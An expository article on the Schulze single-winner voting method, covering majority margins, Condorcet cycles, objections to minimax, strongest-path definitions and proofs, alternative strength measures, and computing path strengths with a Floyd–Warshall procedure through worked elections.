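# The Schulze voting method: strongest paths, Condorcet winners and clones

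## Ranked ballots, majority comparisons and majority cycles

The Schulze method chooses a single winner from ballots on which voters rank the candidates. To decide between two candidates, it compares chains of majority victories. If a majority prefers a to c and a majority prefers c to b, the two victories form a chain from a to b. A chain's strength is the strength of its weakest victory. Candidate a ranks ahead of b when the strongest chain from a to b is stronger than the strongest chain from b to a. Markus Schulze proposed the method in 1997, and many private organisations, including software projects and political parties, now use it for internal votes.

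The Schulze method belongs to a family of voting rules named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If one candidate would beat each of the others in a one-to-one vote, every rule in the family elects that candidate. The rules can give different results only when no such candidate exists, and the Schulze method uses chains of majority comparisons to handle that case.

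### Ballots, counts and margins

A ranked ballot lists the candidates from best to worst. Under the rules in *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018), voters may also rank candidates equally or leave some unranked. Unranked candidates count as tied with each other and worse than every ranked candidate. Gaps in the numbering make no difference, since only the order matters.

Schulze's first worked example has 21 voters and four candidates, and every voter ranks all four:

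| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 8 | a, c, d, b |
| 2 | b, a, d, c |
| 4 | c, d, b, a |
| 4 | d, b, a, c |
| 3 | d, c, b, a |

If only first choices count, a wins with eight votes, against seven for d, four for c and two for b. But 13 of the 21 voters rank b above a, and 11 rank d above a. Comparing the candidates two at a time reveals these majorities, which a count of first choices misses.

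Write N[a,b] for the number of voters who rank a above b. To find N[a,c], go down the table: the eight voters in the first row rank a above c, and so do the two in the second row and the four in the fourth, which makes 14. The other seven rank c above a, so N[c,a] is 7. Doing this for every pair gives the full set of counts, where each row shows how many voters rank that candidate above each of the others:

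| | above a | above b | above c | above d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| **b** | 13 | – | 6 | 2 |
| **c** | 7 | 15 | – | 12 |
| **d** | 11 | 19 | 9 | – |

The margin of a over c is N[a,c] minus N[c,a], here 14 − 7 = 7. A margin is positive when a majority prefers the first candidate to the second. The four candidates form six pairs, with positive margins of 17 for d over b, 9 for c over b, 7 for a over c, 5 for b over a, 3 for c over d, and 1 for d over a.

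These numbers form a directed graph, the majority graph. Its nodes are the candidates, and the weight of the link from one candidate to another is the margin of the first over the second. A drawing needs only the links with positive weights, because the negative ones repeat the same comparisons in reverse. In the 21-voter election, the positive links go from a to c, from b to a, from c to b and d, and from d to a and b.

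The graph contains less information than the ballots. For example, adding one voter who ranks the candidates a, b, c, d and another who ranks them d, c, b, a leaves every margin unchanged. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, call a rule margin-based if it gives the same outcome whenever the margins are the same. The Schulze method is margin-based as long as margins measure the size of a victory.

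Schulze allows the strength of a victory to be measured by the margin, the ratio, the number of votes on the winning side or the number on the losing side. Suppose 60 voters prefer a to b and 40 prefer b to a, while 45 prefer c to d, 20 prefer d to c and 35 rank c and d equally. By margins, c's victory is stronger, 25 against 20. By winning votes, a's victory is stronger, 60 against 45. The measures can disagree only because some voters expressed no preference. When everyone ranks all the candidates without ties, the two counts for each pair add up to the number of voters, so all four measures put the victories in the same order.

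### Condorcet winners, cycles and the Smith set

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in a one-to-one majority comparison. This candidate can have the fewest first choices. *Widest paths and voting systems* (Eppstein, 2024) gives an example in which A has 35% of the first choices, B has 33% and C has 32%. Counting only first choices elects A. Instant-runoff voting, which removes the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those ballots to their next choice, removes C and elects B. But C beats A by 51 to 49 and B by 56 to 44, so C is the Condorcet winner.

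The 21-voter election has no Condorcet winner, because everyone loses to someone: a to b and d, b to c and d, c to a, and d to c. Whenever every candidate loses at least once, the majority graph contains a majority cycle, a ring of candidates in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. Condorcet described the phenomenon in 1785. Three voters are enough to produce it, as in the version that *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* uses:

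| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | x, y, z |
| 2 | y, z, x |
| 3 | z, x, y |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer x to y, voters 1 and 2 prefer y to z, and voters 2 and 3 prefer z to x. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent, because each majority consists of a different pair of voters.

Cycles also occur in real elections. Ding and colleagues cite elections in Minneapolis in 2021 and Glasgow in 2007 that had no Condorcet winner. Cycles cause a problem for any rule, as a second example from Eppstein shows. A beats B by 55 to 45, B beats C by 57 to 43, and C beats A by 51 to 49. If the rule elects B, then C has spoiled the election for A, who would have won a contest against B alone. If it elects C, then A has spoiled it for B, and if it elects A, then B has spoiled it for C. So under any rule that follows the majority between two candidates,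 a loser's withdrawal can sometimes change the result, and the rule can only limit how and when that happens.

The 21-voter election has three cycles. In the first, a beats c by 7 votes, c beats b by 9, and b beats a by 5. In the second, a beats c by 7, c beats d by 3, and d beats a by 1. In the longest, which includes all four candidates, a beats c by 7, c beats d by 3, d beats b by 17, and b beats a by 5.

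When a cycle involves only some of the candidates, the Smith set can narrow the choice of winner. It is the smallest non-empty set of candidates each of whom beats every candidate outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that candidate. If x, y and z form a cycle and all three beat w, the Smith set is x, y and z. In the 21-voter election, the longest cycle passes through all four candidates, so any smaller group has a member who loses to someone outside it. The Smith set therefore contains a, b, c and d and does not narrow the choice.

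### Any pattern of majorities can occur

Much of the argument about voting rules starts from a graph, with no ballots in sight. This is legitimate because of a theorem. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that simple majority voting can produce any pattern whatsoever of who beats whom. The construction takes two ballots for each victory. To make a beat b in a field of four, add these:

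- a, b, c, d
- d, c, a, b

Both ballots rank a above b, but they disagree on every other pair of candidates. Together they therefore add 2 to the margin of a over b and change no other margin. Since n candidates form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, n(n − 1) voters suffice, which is the figure Larson, Matteo and Shelah (2010) give for McGarvey's proof in *What majority decisions are possible with possible abstaining*. For four candidates, twelve voters are enough.

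McGarvey's theorem covers the direction of each victory, and Debord (1987) extended it to the size. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) states both results. Debord's is that any set of margins can come from real ballots if the margins are all even or all odd, with a tied pair counting as a margin of zero. This condition is unavoidable when voters rank everyone without ties, because N[a,b] and N[b,a] then add up to the number of voters, so their difference has the same parity as that number. With 21 voters, every margin must be odd, as 17, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 are.

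Repeating McGarvey's pair of ballots as often as needed produces any even margin. Odd margins need a single starting ballot, which sets every margin to 1 in one direction or the other. Pairs of ballots then correct each margin in steps of 2. If the starting ballot is a, c, d, b, reproducing the graph of the 21-voter election means adding 20 pairs of ballots. The resulting 41 voters cast quite different ballots from the original 21 but produce the same margins, so a margin-based rule must elect the same candidate in both elections.

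### Minimax and the objections to it

If every candidate loses to someone, one natural response is to elect the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest. Simpson (1969) and Kramer (1977) put forward this method, called minimax. In the 21-voter election, a's worst defeat is by 5, b's by 17, c's by 7 and d's by 3, so minimax elects d.

Schulze attributes the long popularity of minimax to the wish to overrule as few voters as possible. If d wins in the 21-ballot example, the largest group that can agree on a replacement is the 12 voters who prefer c. If a wins, 13 voters would rather have b, and if b or c wins, an even larger group would agree on a replacement.

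The case for minimax is strong when there are three candidates. Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Split Cycle*, consider a cycle in which c loses narrowly to a, a loses to b by more, and b loses to c by more still. They judge that electing c is the fairest response to an electorate that is "in a sense incoherent". May's theorem shows that majority rule is the only method for two candidates that meets a few basic requirements, such as equal treatment of voters. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) adds some further requirements and shows that minimax is the only method for three candidates that meets them all, apart from how ties are broken.

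A fourth candidate changes the picture. Take nine voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | x, y, z, w |
| 2 | y, z, x, w |
| 1 | z, x, y, w |
| 1 | w, x, y, z |
| 1 | w, y, z, x |
| 2 | w, z, x, y |

Here x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by six votes to three. All three beat w by five votes to four. The worst defeat for each of x, y and z is by a margin of 3, while w's worst defeat is by a margin of 1, so minimax elects w even though w loses to every other candidate.

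These nine ballots illustrate all three complaints that Schulze set out to answer. J. H. Smith (1973) objected that minimax does not always choose from the top set of candidates, and here w lies outside the Smith set. Nicolaus Tideman (1987) objected that nominating many similar candidates, or clones, can change the result. Every voter here ranks x, y and z next to one another, and x would have beaten w if y and z had not run. Donald Saari (1994) objected that minimax can elect the same candidate when every voter's ranking is reversed. If these nine ballots are reversed, w beats each of the others by five to four, so minimax elects w again, which implies that w is both the best candidate and the worst.

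Bubboloni and Gori (2015), in *On the reversal bias of the Minimax social choice correspondence*, determined exactly when reversing every ballot can leave a sole minimax winner in place. This cannot happen with three or fewer voters, with three or fewer candidates, or in four other small cases, the largest of which has seven voters. For every other combination of numbers of voters and candidates, some set of ballots produces it. They repeat a story from Saari and Barney (2003) in which a department chair reads everyone's ballot upside down, recounts after the mistake is discovered, and announces the same winner.

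If no pair is tied, Smith's and Tideman's objections also apply only with at least four candidates. With three, either there is a Condorcet winner, whom minimax elects, or all three form a cycle and belong to the Smith set. Two clones and an outsider cannot form a cycle, because the outsider either beats both clones or loses to both.

These objections differ in practical importance. Nobody holds elections with reversed ballots, so Saari's objection is about whether the rule rests on a coherent idea of "best". Tideman's is more pressing because a party can decide how many candidates to nominate. Smith's objection concerns rules that can elect someone whom a majority would trade for any other candidate, and such a rule is hard to defend to voters who have just seen this happen.

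### The origin of the Schulze method

Schulze presents the method as a slight modification of minimax that meets all three objections. After he proposed it in 1997, participants in the Election-Methods mailing list, a public forum on voting rules, debated it through 1997 and 1998. The first journal article on the method, Schulze's *A New Monotonic and Clone-Independent Single-Winner Election Method* (2003), appeared in the October issue of Voting matters. It defined the method by margins and called a detailed explanation "overdue", since two software organisations had already adopted the method. The journal's *Editorial* (2003) summarised the article's aim for non-mathematicians as starting from the requirement to elect the Condorcet winner, then satisfying as many other desirable properties as possible. Schulze's *A new monotonic, clone-independent* (2011) followed in the journal Social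 Choice and Welfare.

Participants in the early debate suggested calling the method "beatpath method", "path voting" or "Schwartz sequential dropping", and Holliday and Pacuit call it "Beat Path". Schulze prefers "Schulze method" because, in his view, the other names describe particular ways of computing the winner and could make readers think there are no other ways.

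## Strongest paths and the ranking they produce

A path from x to y is a list of different candidates that starts with x and ends with y. Each step follows a link of the majority graph, and the strength of the path is the weight of its weakest link. In the 21-voter election, the path a, c, b has a strength of 7, because a beats c by 7 and c beats b by 9. The path a, c, d, b includes the largest victory of the election, d's win over b by 17, but its strength is only 3, because c beats d by 3.

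Write P[x,y] for the strength of the strongest path from x to y, so that P[a,b] = 7. Schulze builds the method on two definitions:

- x has a path victory over y if P[x,y] is greater than P[y,x].
- x is a Schulze winner if nobody has a path victory over x.

A path's strength does not depend on its number of steps. A direct link is a path, so P[x,y] is never smaller than the margin of x over y. If x beats y directly but has no path victory over y, some path from y back to x must be at least as strong as the direct win. The direct win is then part of a majority cycle in which every other victory is at least as large.

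The definition resembles an argument between voters. Supporters of b can point out that b beats a by 5. Supporters of a can answer that a beats c by 7 and c beats b by 9, and that both margins are larger than 5.

### The 21-voter election worked by hand

With four candidates, five paths lead from any candidate to any other: the direct link, two paths through one other candidate and two through both others. That makes 60 paths for the twelve ordered pairs, of which only 19 consist entirely of victories. Every ordered pair has at least one of these 19 paths, so the other 41, which each include a defeat, cannot be strongest.

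| From and to | Paths along victories, with strengths | Strongest |
|---|---|---|
| a to b | a, c, b: 7; a, c, d, b: 3 | 7 |
| a to c | a, c: 7 | 7 |
| a to d | a, c, d: 3 | 3 |
| b to a | b, a: 5 | 5 |
| b to c | b, a, c: 5 | 5 |
| b to d | b, a, c, d: 3 | 3 |
| c to a | c, b, a: 5; c, d, b, a: 3; c, d, a: 1 | 5 |
| c to b | c, b: 9; c, d, b: 3 | 9 |
| c to d | c, d: 3 | 3 |
| d to a | d, b, a: 5; d, a: 1 | 5 |
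| d to b | d, b: 17; d, a, c, b: 1 | 17 |
| d to c | d, b, a, c: 5; d, a, c: 1 | 5 |

Some of these entries can be checked easily without listing paths. Candidate d loses only to c, by 3, so no path to d can be stronger than 3. Candidate b beats only a, by 5, so no path from b can be stronger than 5.

Here are the same strengths in a grid, where each row shows P from that candidate to each of the others:

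| | to a | to b | to c | to d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| **b** | 5 | – | 5 | 3 |
| **c** | 5 | 9 | – | 3 |
| **d** | 5 | 17 | 5 | – |

Comparing each entry with its mirror image across the diagonal gives the path victories. Candidate d has a path victory over a (5 to 3), b (17 to 3) and c (5 to 3). Candidate a has path victories over b and c (both 7 to 5), and c has one over b (9 to 5). The order is therefore d, a, c, b, and d is the Schulze winner.

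This order goes against two direct majorities. Candidate c beats d by 3 but ranks below d, and b beats a by 5 but ranks below a. The second reversal is justified because a, b and c form a majority cycle whose smallest victory is 5. Any ranking must therefore go against a majority of at least 5, and the order d, a, c, b goes against none larger than that. The chain from a to b is not evidence that voters would choose a if only a and b were running, since 13 of the 21 voters prefer b to a. The chain joins two majorities made up of partly different people, and only the eight voters with the ballot a, c, d, b rank a above c and c above b.

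A candidate who loses to everyone has no path of victories to anybody, so the definition of path strength must cover this case. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) sets P to 0 when no path exists. Arora, Eppstein and Huynh (2026), in *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect*, keep the negative links in the graph, so a path always exists but its strength may be negative. They note that leaving these links out, as Schulze did in 2003, does not change the order of the candidates. Suppose x beats y and every path back from y to x includes a defeat. Under both conventions, x has the path victory, because P[x,y] is positive and P[y,x] is zero or negative. If x and y tie, the direct links between them both have weight 0, so neither strength is negative.

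### Why path victories cannot form a cycle

Direct majorities can form cycles, and a ranking based on paths would be no improvement if path victories could do the same. They cannot, and the proof needs only one fact about path strengths. For any three candidates x, y and z:

P[x,z] ≥ min(P[x,y], P[y,z])

This holds because the strongest path from x to y can be joined to the strongest path from y to z, and the weakest link on the whole route is the weaker of the two paths' weakest links. If the route visits a candidate twice, it is not a path as defined above, but cutting out the loop between the two visits only removes links, which cannot make the weakest one weaker. The result is a path from x to z at least as strong as the right-hand side.

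Now suppose that x has a path victory over y, and y has one over z. In symbols, P[x,y] > P[y,x] and P[y,z] > P[z,y]. The claim is that x has a path victory over z. Applying the inequality to the same three candidates in three different orders gives:

1. P[x,z] ≥ min(P[x,y], P[y,z])
2. P[y,x] ≥ min(P[y,z], P[z,x])
3. P[z,y] ≥ min(P[z,x], P[x,y])

**Case 1: P[x,y] ≥ P[y,z].** By inequality 1, the strongest path from x to z is at least as strong as the one from y to z. Next, consider the way back from z to x. If it were stronger than P[z,y], we could follow it and then go on from x to y. That second part is also stronger than P[z,y], because P[x,y] ≥ P[y,z] > P[z,y]. The result would be a route from z to y stronger than the strongest path from z to y, which inequality 3 rules out. So P[z,x] is at most P[z,y], and putting the pieces together gives:

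P[z,x] ≤ P[z,y] < P[y,z] ≤ P[x,z]

**Case 2: P[x,y] < P[y,z].** Here inequality 1 shows that the strongest path from x to z is at least as strong as the one from x to y. If the way back from z to x were stronger than P[y,x], we could go from y to z first and then follow it to x. The part from y to z is stronger than P[y,x] too, because P[y,z] > P[x,y] > P[y,x]. This would give a route from y to x stronger than the strongest path from y to x, contrary to inequality 2. So P[z,x] is at most P[y,x], which gives:

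P[z,x] ≤ P[y,x] < P[x,y] ≤ P[x,z]

In both cases P[x,z] is greater than P[z,x], which completes the proof.

The 21-voter election has an example of case 2. Candidate d has a path victory of strength 5 over candidate a, and candidate a has one of strength 7 over candidate c. The chain of inequalities becomes P[c,d] ≤ P[a,d] < P[d,a] ≤ P[d,c], or 3 ≤ 3 < 5 ≤ 5.

The argument depends only on comparing strengths, so it works for any measure that ranks the links from weakest to strongest, even if some links are equally strong.

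### Why a winner exists and is usually unique

Because path victories are transitive, there is always at least one Schulze winner. To find one, we can start with any candidate and repeatedly move to another who has a path victory over the current one. By transitivity, each new candidate has a path victory over all the earlier ones, so the search never returns to a candidate it has left. There are finitely many candidates, so the search ends at one over whom nobody has a path victory.

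The search also shows that every losing candidate loses to at least one winner. If there is only one winner, that candidate must have a path victory over everybody else.

Several candidates can win together, but not if all the links have different strengths. Suppose x and y are both winners. Neither has a path victory over the other, so P[x,y] and P[y,x] are equal. Call this common value s. Each strongest path has a weakest link of weight s, and only one link in the whole graph has that weight. Both paths must therefore contain it. If the link leads from u to v, the two paths look like this:

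- from x to y: x, …, u, v, …, y
- from y to x: y, …, u, v, …, x

Candidate v is neither x nor y. It comes after the start of both paths, and a path never returns to its start.

After v, both paths use only links stronger than s. The end of the path from y to x runs from v to x, so P[v,x] > s. P[x,v] is at most s, because otherwise we could go from x to v and then follow the end of the path from x to y, giving a route from x to y stronger than s. So P[v,x] > s ≥ P[x,v], and v has a path victory over x, which contradicts the assumption that x is a winner.

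Schulze uses this result to show that ties for first place become rare in large elections. For a fixed number of candidates, the proportion of possible sets of ballots without a unique winner approaches zero as the number of voters grows, because two links become less likely to have exactly the same strength.

### The order below the winner can have gaps

In the 21-voter election the path victories rank all four candidates. This is not guaranteed, even if every margin is different. Schulze gives an example with 63 voters. Call the candidates w, x, y and z. The six margins are:

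| Victory | Margin |
|---|---|
| y over z | 33 |
| w over x | 27 |
| w over y | 21 |
| x over z | 15 |
| z over w | 9 |
| x over y | 3 |

Candidate w wins because it has a path victory over x, y and z. Candidates x and y each have a path victory over z, but neither has one over the other. The strongest path from x to y is x, z, w, y, and the strongest path from y to x is y, z, w, x. The weakest link on both paths is the one from z to w, so P[x,y] and P[y,x] are both 9. The direct win of x over y does not break this tie, because its margin of 3 is smaller than 9.

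A larger electorate would not remove this gap, because a single victory limits the paths in both directions and the gap does not depend on two victories being the same size. If a few voters changed their minds, the margin of z's win over w would change slightly, but that win would still be the weakest link both ways. This can happen further down the order but not at the top because, as in the uniqueness proof, the candidate at the end of the shared link, here w, has a path victory over both of the candidates in question.

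The path victories therefore form a strict partial order, a transitive ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. When all link strengths differ, this order has exactly one candidate at the top and one at the bottom. The bottom candidate is unique because reversing every link swaps P[x,y] and P[y,x], which turns the order upside down, and the reversed graph also has a unique winner.

Arora and colleagues proved that nothing more can be said in general. For any partial order with one top and one bottom candidate, some set of ballots makes the Schulze method produce exactly that order. They construct the majority graph directly, using different weights from four ranges:

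- Large weights go on the links from the top candidate to every candidate in the middle, and from every candidate in the middle to the bottom one.
- Medium weights go on the link from x to y whenever both are in the middle and the desired order places x above y.
- A small weight goes on the link from the bottom candidate to the top one.
- Tiny weights go on the links between candidates in the middle whom the order should leave unranked, in either direction.

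This construction produces the desired order. For any two middle candidates x and y, there is always a path from x to the bottom candidate, then to the top one, then to y. Its strength is small because it includes the link from bottom to top. A stronger path has to stay in the middle and use only medium links. These links copy the desired order, which is transitive, so such a path exists exactly when x belongs above y. If the order leaves x and y unranked, the strongest paths in both directions use the link from bottom to top, so they have the same strength. The top candidate ranks above the middle ones because its links to them are large, while every path back to it must use the small link. The same reasoning in reverse puts the bottom candidate last.

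Schulze's 63-voter example has this form. Its large weights are 33, 27, 21 and 15, its small weight is 9, and its tiny weight is 3. It needs no medium weights because the order leaves the only two candidates in the middle unranked.

The theorem matters to anyone who needs a ranking as well as a winner. Suppose six candidates compete and the path victories put one first and one last. Among the other four, p is above q and r is above s, with no path victory between the two pairs. The result then does not determine whether p or r came second. Arora and colleagues conclude that one cannot rely on the method to rank all the candidates. Under Schulze's more permissive definition, every complete ranking that agrees with all the path victories is a possible result. In the 63-voter election, both w, x, y, z and w, y, x, z qualify. An organisation that wants to fill several posts from one ranking would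 still need a rule for choosing between the possible rankings.

### Ties for first place

Small elections can have several winners. Schulze takes an example with nine voters from Hoag and Hallett (1926):

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | p, q, r, s |
| 2 | r, q, s, p |
| 2 | s, p, q, r |
| 2 | s, q, r, p |

Here q beats r by 5 and s beats p by 3. The other four victories, p over q, p over r, q over s and r over s, have margins of 1. The strongest paths from q to r and from s to p are the direct links, with strengths of 5 and 3. Every other strongest path has a strength of 1. So the only path victories are q over r and s over p, and both q and s win.

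The example also shows that "unranked" does not mean "equally good". There is no path victory between p and q, or between p and r. If this made p equal to both, q and r would have to be equal to each other, but q has a path victory over r.

Schulze proves that when several candidates tie for the win, adding a single suitable ballot can make any one of them the sole winner. In another of his examples, with 23 voters, r beats s by 9, p beats r by 7, s beats p by 7, r beats q by 5, s beats q by 3 and q beats p by 1. The direct link from p to r has strength 7, and so does the path from r through s to p, so p and r are tied. Adding a voter with the ranking p, r, s, q raises p's margin over r to 8 and lowers s's margin over p to 6, so p wins alone. If the added voter's ranking is r, s, p, q instead, those two margins move the other way and r wins alone.

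In the proof, the extra ballot ranks the favoured winner first and every other candidate below the one just before them on the strongest path from the winner. Where this leaves a choice, candidates with stronger paths back to the winner rank higher. This ballot strengthens every link on the strongest paths from the winner and weakens the links that the return paths depend on.

In an actual election nobody gets to add such a ballot. One of the tie-breaking methods that Schulze suggests is to draw an existing ballot at random and elect the tied winner whom it ranks highest. If the ballot ranks them equally, the officials can draw another. The draw must decide only between the winners, or at least must leave the existing path victories alone. It is tempting to go further and use one ballot to settle every pair that the path victories leave unranked, but an example by Arora and colleagues shows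 how this can fail. Four voters rank three candidates:

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | C, A, B |
| 3 | A, C, B |
| 4 | B, C, A |

Three voters prefer A to B and one prefers B to A, so A's margin over B is 2. The voters split evenly between A and C and between B and C, so every link to or from C has weight 0. The path from B through C to A therefore has strength 0, which is weaker than A's direct link to B. This gives A a path victory over B. The other two pairs are unranked, so A and C are the winners.

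Suppose the officials draw voter 4's ballot, which ranks B first, C second and A third. If they use it only to choose between the winners, C is elected because the ballot ranks C above A. If they use it for both unranked pairs, B goes above C and C goes above A. But A already has a path victory over B, so the three results form a cycle and there is no ranking.

Arora and colleagues propose changing the weights slightly instead. They put all the links in a random order and, with m candidates, add i/m² to the weight of the link in position i. A graph with m candidates has m(m − 1) links, counting each direction separately, so every addition is less than 1. Margins are whole numbers, so a path victory has a lead of at least 1 and remains a victory after the change. All the weights now differ, so by the uniqueness proof there is only one winner. The procedure treats all the candidates alike.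 It does not guarantee a complete ranking, though, because gaps like the one in the 63-voter election occur even when all the weights differ. Ties also need more careful handling to prevent near-identical candidates from gaining an advantage from them.

### Four measures of a victory's strength

Everything so far has used margins. When n voters rank all the candidates without ties, the four measures of strength agree, because each depends only on N[x,y]:

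| Measure | Strength of the link from x to y |
|---|---|
| Margin | 2N[x,y] − n |
| Ratio | N[x,y] / (n − N[x,y]) |
| Winning votes | N[x,y] |
| Losing votes | n − N[x,y], where fewer means stronger |

By each measure, a victory becomes stronger as N[x,y] grows, and the method uses only the order of the victories by strength. In the 21-voter election, switching from margins to winning votes changes the strengths from 17, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 to 19, 15, 14, 13, 12 and 11. The strongest paths stay the same and d still wins.

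Ballots with equal rankings break this agreement. Take 14 voters, nine of whom name only one candidate:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 6 | x, with y and z unranked |
| 5 | y, z, x |
| 3 | z, with x and y unranked |

Candidate x beats y by six votes to five, y beats z by five to three, and z beats x by eight to six. In a cycle of three, the Schulze winner is the candidate who suffers the weakest defeat, because the path back along the other two victories is stronger than that defeat. The measures disagree about which defeat this is:

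| Victory | Margin | Ratio | Winning votes | Losing votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x over y | 1 | 1.20 | 6 | 5 |
| y over z | 2 | 1.67 | 5 | 3 |
| z over x | 2 | 1.33 | 8 | 6 |
| **Weakest victory** | x over y | x over y | y over z | z over x |
| **Winner** | y | y | z | x |

So each of the three candidates wins under at least one measure. Schulze constructs a four-candidate election in which each of the four measures produces a different winner.

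All four satisfy a basic requirement that Schulze calls positive responsiveness, meaning that a link becomes stronger if it gains support without gaining opposition, or loses opposition without losing support. Choosing between them requires further criteria, which favor different choices. Woodall (1994) proposed that a candidate should not win if fewer voters rank that candidate above at least one other than rank some other candidate first. In the 14-voter election, margins and ratios elect y, even though only five voters rank y above anyone and six rank x first.

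Winning votes can never produce such a result. Suppose more voters put x first than rank y at all. Everyone who puts x first prefers x to y, so x's link to y has at least as many winning votes as x has first choices. Every path from y to x begins with a link from y to some candidate, and that link has fewer winning votes because only voters who rank y can prefer y to anyone. Every such path is therefore weaker than x's link to y, so x has a path victory over y. Schulze proves the same for losing votes.

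Margins have the advantage that two new voters with exactly opposite rankings never change the result. With winning votes, they can change it if the new ballots contain equal rankings. For example, suppose eight voters join the 14. Four rank y first and x and z equal below it, and the other four rank x and z equal first and y last, so the two groups have exactly opposite rankings. The new totals are ten to nine for x over y, nine to seven for y over z, and eight to six for z over x, as before. By winning votes, the weakest victory is now z's over x, and the winner changes from z to x. By margins, the winner is still y.

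The disagreement is over what a voter means by ranking two candidates equally. With margins, an equal ranking has the same effect as half a vote for each candidate against the other. With winning votes, it adds nothing to the strength of whichever victory results, so a victory counts as weak if few voters preferred one candidate to the other, even if it is lopsided. Schulze's draft of statutory rules for the method uses margins.

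## Computing the strongest paths

Four candidates gave 60 paths to list. With ten candidates, there are 109,601 paths from any one candidate to any other, or almost ten million in all. A computer can still find all 90 path strengths in 720 short steps, because every strongest path can be built from shorter ones.

Computer scientists call this the widest-path problem. If the links are network connections and the weights are their capacities, the strength of a path is the amount of traffic it can carry. Arora and colleagues mention routing high-bandwidth traffic as a common use. When each connection has the same capacity in both directions, a single tree of connections contains a widest path between every two points. This shortcut does not work in a majority graph because the two directions have opposite weights.

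### The Floyd–Warshall procedure

Schulze computes the strengths with the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which dates from 1962 and is best known for finding shortest routes. It normally adds up the steps in each route and takes the smallest sum. Finding the strongest paths requires only two substitutions. Min replaces addition, because the strength of a path is that of its weakest link, and max replaces min, because the best path is the strongest one.

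The table P initially holds the margins and holds the path strengths at the end. A second table, pred, records the last candidate before k on the strongest path from j to k found so far.

```
for each ordered pair j, k of different candidates:
    P[j,k] = margin of j over k
    pred[j,k] = j

for each candidate i:                  (the pivot)
    for each candidate j other than i:
        for each candidate k other than i and j:
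            s = min(P[j,i], P[i,k])
            if s > P[j,k]:
                P[j,k] = s
                pred[j,k] = pred[i,k]
```

For each pivot i, the procedure checks whether the path from j to k through i is stronger than the strongest path found so far. It only compares strengths, so it works equally well whether strength is measured by ratios, winning votes or losing votes.

One pass is enough, even though a strongest path may run through many candidates. The proof uses the fact that, after each pivot, P[j,k] is the strength of the strongest path from j to k whose intermediate candidates have all served as pivots.

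Before the first pivot, paths can't use intermediate candidates, so the only path from j to k is the direct link. P[j,k] is its margin, so the statement holds. Now suppose the statement holds when candidate i becomes the pivot. The strongest path that may also use i either avoids i or passes through it once. If it avoids i, P[j,k] already has the right value. If it passes through i, it consists of a path from j to i and a path from i to k, each with only earlier pivots as intermediate candidates. The strongest such paths have strengths P[j,i] and P[i,k], so the whole path is no stronger than the smaller of the two.

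The new value cannot be too high either, because joining the strongest paths from j to i and from i to k, then removing any loop as before, gives a path at least that strong. The statement therefore still holds after pivot i. After the last pivot, every candidate is allowed as an intermediate, so P[j,k] is the strength of the strongest path from j to k.

### The 21-voter election, pivot by pivot

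The starting table for the 21-voter election contains the twelve margins, negative ones included:

| | to a | to b | to c | to d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | −5 | 7 | −1 |
| **b** | 5 | – | −9 | −17 |
| **c** | −7 | 9 | – | 3 |
| **d** | 1 | 17 | −3 | – |

Each pivot requires six checks, one for each ordered pair of the other three candidates. Of the 24 checks, nine lead to a change:

| Pivot | Entries that change |
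|---|---|
| a | b to c: −9 becomes 5; b to d: −17 becomes −1; d to c: −3 becomes 1 |
| b | c to a: −7 becomes 5; d to a: 1 becomes 5; d to c: 1 becomes 5 |
| c | a to b: −5 becomes 7; a to d: −1 becomes 3; b to d: −1 becomes 3 |
| d | none |

The entry from d to c changes twice. With a as the pivot, the algorithm finds the path d, a, c, with strength 1. When b becomes the pivot, the entry from b to c already holds the strength of the path b, a, c, so combining it with the link from d to b gives the path d, b, a, c, with strength 5. Using d as the pivot improves no entry, because the only victory over d has a margin of 3 and every entry is already at least 3. The final table matches the strengths found by listing paths.

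The other table, pred, ends up like this:

| | to a | to b | to c | to d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | c | a | c |
| **b** | b | – | a | c |
| **c** | b | c | – | c |
| **d** | b | d | a | – |

The path from one candidate to another can be read backwards along the first candidate's row. In row d, the entry under c is a, the entry under a is b, and the entry under b is d, so the path from d to c is d, b, a, c. An organisation can publish this path with the result, and anyone who has the margins can check its strength.

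### Why the pivot must be in the outer loop

Schulze warns that the order of the three loops matters. Programmers can easily get it wrong, because it may seem more natural to take each pair j, k in turn and try every intermediate candidate for it. That version never returns to a pair, even if later steps raise the entries used to compute its value.

In the 21-voter election, the wrong version happens to produce the right table if the program lists the candidates as a, b, c, d, which can hide the error. If the program lists them as d, c, b, a, it processes the pair d, c first, while the entry from d to a is still 1 and the entry from b to c is still −9. The best strength it can find from d to c is therefore 1, and it never returns to this pair to find the correct value of 5.

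By the path strengths in the final table, c then beats d (3 to 1), d beats a (5 to 3), a beats c (7 to 5), and all three beat b. Every candidate loses to another, so the program reports no winner, which the transitivity proof shows to be impossible. A test using only the alphabetical list would not have revealed the mistake.

### Counting ballots usually costs more than finding paths

For m candidates, the procedure makes m(m − 1)(m − 2) checks, which is 24 for four candidates and 970,200 for a hundred. Its running time is O(m³), meaning that for large m it grows at most in proportion to m³.

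Election officials must first turn the ballots into margins. Each ballot ranks m(m − 1)/2 pairs of candidates, so counting takes O(nm²) time and the whole computation takes O(nm² + m³). The 21-voter election requires 126 comparisons on ballots and only 24 checks for paths. With 10,000 voters and a hundred candidates, there are 49.5 million comparisons and fewer than a million checks. Counting is the larger part of the work whenever there are more than about twice as many voters as candidates, as in almost every election. Polling stations can easily divide this work by counting their own ballots and adding their tables together.

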